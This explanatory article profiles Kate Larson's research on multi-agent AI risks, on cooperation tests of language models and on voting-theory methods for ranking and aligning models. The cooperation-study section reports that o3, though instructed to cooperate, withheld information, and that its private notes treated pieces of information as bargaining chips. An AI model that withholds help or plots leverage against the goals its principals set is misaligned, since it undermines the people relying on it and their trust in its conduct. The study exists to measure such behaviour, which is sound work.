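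The report defines conflict broadly, as any case where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but taking too much destroyed the resource. Even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

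Collusion is cooperation that society doesn't want. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The software may have learned that price wars are unprofitable without anyone programming it to collude, but the margins alone don't show how it arrived at its prices.

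The report also names seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another doesn't.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training or competition favours agents with harmful traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another in feedback loops, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets.
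- Commitment and trust: agents miss shared gains because they can't make credible promises.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents create new openings for attackers.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which greater ability may even make worse. Bargaining with unequal information, a subject close to Larson's doctoral work, shows why. Suppose a used car is worth 10 to a buyer, who can make one offer. The seller's lowest acceptable price is either 4 or 8, with equal chance, and only the seller knows which. An offer of 8 always succeeds and earns the buyer 2. An offer of 4 succeeds half the time and earns 6, for an average of 3. Even a cleverer buyer would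 therefore offer 4, and half the time there would be no sale, although both sides could have gained from one.

The report also weakens one of the arguments from 2020. Hammond and colleagues warn that people with more agents, or more powerful ones, may be able to exploit everyone else, in which case gains in coercive skill would not cancel out.

### Larson's own view of the risks

When AIhub asked Larson which of these risks people most underrate, she said, "I'm not sure how I would prioritize them," but she stressed trust and commitment. One agent can often do its part only if it trusts another to do the same, and she said researchers don't always have good ways of reasoning about this in multiagent systems.

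She also worried that agents with similar interests could misread one another's intentions slightly and end up with a very bad outcome. She gave the prisoner's dilemma as the classic example of failed cooperation, but the stag hunt, a game Dafoe and colleagues also use, fits this worry better. In their version, two hunters get 1 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts hares gets 0 whatever the other does. Both would prefer to hunt the stag together, but a hunter who is less than about 55% sure that the other will join in does better with hares, so doubt alone can stop them from cooperating.

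Larson said that such errors could cascade and could be more serious among large numbers of AI systems that react very quickly. "So, we need safeguards in place," she concluded, but she did not name any. Hammond and colleagues want developers, who now mostly test agents in isolation, to test them together. They also propose IDs for agents and ways to undo an agent's actions, and point to the automatic breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

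Larson said that if someone had asked her five years earlier whether language models this good were on the way, she would have answered, "No, it's not happening." Researchers in her field now face a new question about what changes when agents negotiate in text. In the field's classical models, an agent chooses from a defined set of moves, such as bids, whereas an agent that negotiates in words can say almost anything.

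### Does cooperation come with capability?

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, tested language models in a game where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all running on the same model, hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who holds what. In each of 20 rounds, agents can ask for pieces, send copies of their own and submit finished tasks. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

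The obvious best policy is to ask for everything one needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit as soon as possible. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each and compared the results with that figure. They then repeated the game with software making all the requests, so any remaining shortfall should come from agents failing to share. In another version, the software answered every request, so the shortfall should come from agents failing to ask or submit.

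| Model | Tasks completed, as % of the maximum | With requests automated | With replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

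OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini. It played almost perfectly when software did the sharing, so the rest of the task was clearly within its ability. The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes contained explicit talk of withholding information or using it as leverage. One described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game gave agents nothing to bargain for. Yadav and colleagues found no such talk in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

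It is less clear that o3-mini was unwilling to share. It answered 95% of requests in the original game. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests instead, although automating them should not make a team perform worse. The large number of automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, in which case this version of the game measured more than willingness to share.

Yadav and colleagues found little correlation between the models' cooperation scores and their capability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.16, but with only eight models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

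The comparison of o3 with o3-mini is more useful than the correlation for assessing the prediction in *Nature*, because it shows that a more capable model can be a worse partner even when it loses nothing by helping. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is harder to interpret, because the experiment can't show whether the model learned to cooperate as a by-product of general training or Google trained it to.

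When Yadav and colleagues added the best policy to the instructions, GPT-5-mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83%. When they gave agents a bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, o3's output nearly tripled but reached only about half of the maximum.

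## Voting theory for ranking and aligning AI models, 2023 to 2026

Yadav and colleagues took their capability ratings from Chatbot Arena, which turns the votes of many users into a single ranking of language models. Since 2023, Larson and her colleagues have applied voting theory to such problems. They first treated each test as a voter that ranks the AI systems. They later treated human feedback the same way, with people as the voters and a model's possible answers as the candidates.

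### Tests as voters

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues explained the idea with an imaginary pentathlon. Agents A, B and C compete in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. Nobody can sensibly add a cycling time to a swimming score, but each event produces a ranking, and the five rankings can serve as votes. The agents finish A > B > C in one event, A > C > B in another, C > A > B in two, and B > C > A in the last.

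C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events, and ahead of B in three. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes.

Elo, the rating system for chess players, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Here it rates A and C equally instead of putting C first, because each wins six of its ten head-to-head comparisons. Four of A's wins come against B, the weakest of the three.

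Elo's predictions can also go wrong when the list includes near-copies of a player. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B on the list, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. AI developers often test slight variations of one system, so this can easily happen by accident, and a developer could also do it on purpose.

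Lanctot and colleagues wanted a rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, ignores near-copies, and is consistent across sets of tests. Consistency here means that if two separate sets give the same winner, the combined set does too. No rule that always names a definite winner can both be consistent in this way and always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. They recommended maximal lotteries, which avoid the conflict by sometimes giving several winners, each with a probability.

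Voting does not determine which tests should count. If the judges drop one of the two events that C won, C only ties with both A and B. Rankings also discard margins, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Every agent takes part in every event of the pentathlon, but real comparisons of AI systems are missing some results, and classic voting rules usually assume complete data. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the ranking that disagrees least with the available votes, counting one disagreement each time a vote puts a pair of agents in the opposite order. By this measure, the best ranking for the pentathlon is C > A > B, with five disagreements.

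| Vote | Number of votes | Pairs in the opposite order to C > A > B | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 1 | A and C, B and C | 2 |
| A > C > B | 1 | A and C | 1 |
| C > A > B | 2 | None | 0 |
| B > C > A | 1 | B and C, A and B | 2 |

The runner-up, A > C > B, has six. Three agents have only six possible rankings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Lanctot and colleagues instead give each agent a rating and sort by it. These ratings are hard to improve in small steps because the number of disagreements changes only when two agents swap places. A small change in a rating usually leaves the count the same, so a computer can't tell from it whether to raise or lower the rating.

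They solved this by replacing the count with a smooth approximation. For every vote that puts agent $a$ above agent $b$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}},$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the ratings and $\tau$ controls how sharply the penalty changes. With $\tau = 1$, the penalty is 0.27 if $a$ is rated one point higher than $b$, and 0.73 if it is rated one point lower. At a difference of ten points, it is almost exactly 0 or 1. Ratings of 20 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C give a total penalty of almost exactly 5, the number of disagreements.

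Elo predicts results with a similar curve, but when researchers fit Elo ratings to data, the penalty for a wrong prediction keeps growing with the size of the error. The new penalty never exceeds 1 per comparison. Lanctot and colleagues illustrated the effect with two votes for A > B > C and three for C > A > B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival by three votes to two. But A has seven head-to-head wins in total to C's six, so Elo ranks A first, while Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks C first.

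Lanctot and colleagues proved that the ratings with the lowest possible total penalty always place a Condorcet winner highest, but a computer may not find those ratings. On data from real elections, sports and other sources, their main procedure put the Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of cases in every size group up to 500 options, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500.

For 865 sets of votes with at most ten options, the researchers could compare the result with the best ranking, calculated exactly. The average share of pairs in a different order ranged from 0 to 4.3%, depending on the number of options. It was highest with six options, where 4.3% is less than one of the 15 pairs.

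A harder test used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players. The games involved 52,958 people, and fewer than one pair in 2,000 had played each other. Lanctot and colleagues fitted ratings to most of the games and used them to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so guessing would put 10.5 pairs in the wrong order on average. The average was 8.34 for Elo, 8.10 for Soft Condorcet Optimization, and 8.05 for a variant with a different smooth penalty.

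The improvement over Elo is small, about one percentage point in the share of pairs predicted correctly. It is also slightly overstated, because 8.10 and 8.05 are the lowest errors the two versions reached before further fitting made them worse. And the best variant doesn't always respect Condorcet winners. In the example with two votes for A > B > C and three for C > A > B, it ranks A first, as Elo does. So the Diplomacy result isn't evidence that respecting Condorcet winners improves predictions.

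Larson and nine co-authors shared the 2025 AAMAS award for this paper, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Kate Larson wins Paper Award at AAMAS* (2025).

Google DeepMind has since used Soft Condorcet Optimization to compare game-playing algorithms. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write new search algorithms for playing games. They compared these with 15 established algorithms on more than 400 games, treating each game as a ballot and using the method to combine the ballots.

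The ratings fell between about 490 and 512 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so Li and colleagues also reported how often one algorithm outranked another. On the 50 training games, the new algorithms averaged 509, only slightly above the 504 scored by PUCT, a standard algorithm, but they outranked it in 65% of the games. Lanctot is one of the four authors, so the paper isn't evidence that outsiders have adopted the method.

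### Whose values should a model follow?

Larson addressed this question in an online seminar on February 25, 2026, according to *Who decides what AI values?* (2026) from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. According to the abstract, current training methods typically average human feedback into a single "one-size-fits-all" model, which can silence minority voices, fails to handle conflicting cultural norms, and ignores basic democratic principles. Larson's alternative is pluralistic alignment, which means training AI systems to respect differing human values without averaging them. She wants explicit rules for combining people's preferences. The institute planned to post a recording online. It also listed four of her papers, which take quite different approaches to the problem, as suggested reading.

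She criticizes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices, using essentially the same formula as Elo. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If people disagree because their values differ, the disagreement is resolved through the scores, by a rule that no one openly chose.

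*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which Larson co-wrote, shows that standard training can override a majority. Suppose five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue is the first choice of three of the five people, but red has seven head-to-head wins across all the rankings to blue's six, so standard training teaches the model to answer "red". Elo fails on the same votes when the options are agents instead of colours.

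The fault arises because standard reward training implicitly uses a voting rule. Earlier researchers had proved that it ranks answers by Borda count, which scores each option by its number of head-to-head wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Real reward training meets neither condition, and the resulting model can rank an answer above one that everybody prefers to it.

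### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. Let $M_{ab}$ be the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

$$p^{\top} M q \ge 0$$

for every other lottery $q$. The left side is the expected majority margin when one answer comes from $p$ and the other from $q$.

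With the pentathlon votes, C beats both A and B by one vote. Any lottery that gives A or B a chance loses on average to one that always picks C, so the maximal lottery always picks C. Suppose instead that three people's preferences form a cycle: red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each by two votes to one. If a model always picks the same colour, a majority prefers another. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third, for the same reason that a careful player of rock, paper, scissors plays each move a third of the time.

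Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that an existing family of training methods, Nash learning from human feedback, aims at this lottery. These methods train a model to produce answers that people would prefer to any rival model's, without giving the answers scores. To test the idea, the researchers gave 2,048 artificial comparisons of colours to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B.

| Preferences | Answer after standard training | Answer after lottery-based training |
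|---|---|---|
| Two people: red > green > blue; three people: blue > red > green | Red | Blue |
| The same people, without green | Blue | Blue |
| A three-way cycle | Always green, an arbitrary choice | Each colour about a third of the time |

Standard training gives a particularly odd result in the second row, where adding green, which nobody likes best, changes the answer from blue to red. Maximal lotteries don't remove this problem completely. In the cycle, red and blue are equally likely when green is available, but one of them would win outright without it.

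A choice among three one-word answers is much simpler than ordinary conversation, where a model could phrase the same answer in many ways. Adding exact copies of an answer leaves a maximal lottery unchanged, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can shift it, however similar they are. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two sentences may not reveal what a person really prefers, and that the right answer depends on context.

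Blue isn't obviously the better answer, either. Two of the five people rank it last, whereas everyone ranks red first or second. The Borda count tends to favour compromises like red. On the other hand, comparisons don't reveal how strongly people feel, so a method can lose average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, when people's choices are very consistent, the worst case for standard reward training is at least about twice as bad as for a maximal lottery.

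The maximal lottery is a weak answer to Larson's concern about minority voices. If 51% of people have the same favourite answer, that answer gets all the weight, and the favourites of the other 49% get none. The lottery mixes answers only when there is no clear majority choice.

### Fair statements for a group

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) propose a different lottery that does more for minorities by maximizing the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. If two people want only statement X and a third wants only statement Y, it picks X two thirds of the time and Y one third, whereas a maximal lottery would always pick X. They prove that no subgroup could do better with a share of the probability proportional to its size. The calculation requires a list of all the statements under consideration, which quickly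 becomes too long, and many groups need a single statement rather than a lottery.

For a single statement, Blair and Larson try to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. They represent each person with a language model given that person's written opinion, and they build the statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They assume that a person likes a text more if that person's model gives it a higher probability. Their best method keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step.

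They compared the methods by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the typical probability of each token, so lower is better. On three issues, the new method averaged 2.87 for the least satisfied person, while picking the best of four ordinary drafts gave 6.35. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements and improves them through criticism and voting, scored 9.67 when it used the same language model as the new method and 15.69 in its original form.

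This comparison favours the new method, which directly optimizes the measure used to compare the methods. The measure is also a doubtful proxy for approval. Blair and Larson checked it against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found the correlation "still somewhat low" even when the model was given each person's full opinion. They advise groups to use the statements as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

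Better models of individual people would help align AI models. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a chatbot question people about examples of an AI agent's behaviour, then used each conversation to predict that person's judgement of new cases. In studies with 30 participants, these predictions were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar method without the reflective conversation.

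### When models train on their own output

A fair rule may still have unwelcome effects if a developer applies it again and again. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, which Larson also co-wrote, study a model that trains mostly on text from its own earlier versions. In each round, the model's owner selects outputs for training. The public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share, and these join the data for the next round. There are three long-run outcomes:

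- If the owner and the public have the same favourite outputs, only those survive. Perfect agreement therefore destroys variety.
- If some of their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive. For example, if the owner likes jokes and recipes best and the public likes recipes and poems, the model ends up producing only recipes.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public can only choose among them.

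Falahati and colleagues also present an impossibility theorem. When the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point.

The owner's advantage depends on the paper's assumption that each new model exactly reproduces what the owner selected. If every round instead multiplied an output's share by one fixed factor for the owner's taste and another for the public's, the order of the two steps would not matter, and the outputs with the best combined score would survive.

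Their experiment with GPT-2, a small, old language model, is inconclusive. The owner and the public cared only about sentence length. When they disagreed, the public wanted five or six words, and the model's sentences settled at about four. Falahati and colleagues take this as a sign that the public chose within the owner's range. But they give that range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and four words fits only the second. They also assume that people's tastes never change, although what people read may well influence what they like.

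### Learning new rules

In her January 2026 interview with AIhub, Larson called her group's research on consensus statements preliminary. She admired Polis, a system for gathering opinions and finding points of agreement, but had not worked on it.

Her new project uses machine learning to find rules, whereas researchers in social choice usually list desirable properties and prove which voting rules have them. She hopes that the learned rules, which she calls institutions, can also guide the behaviour of AI agents. The agents would be learning too, so a good rule might stop working once they adapt to it. Larson therefore asked how such systems could behave well "even as the rules themselves evolve". She had no concrete results yet.
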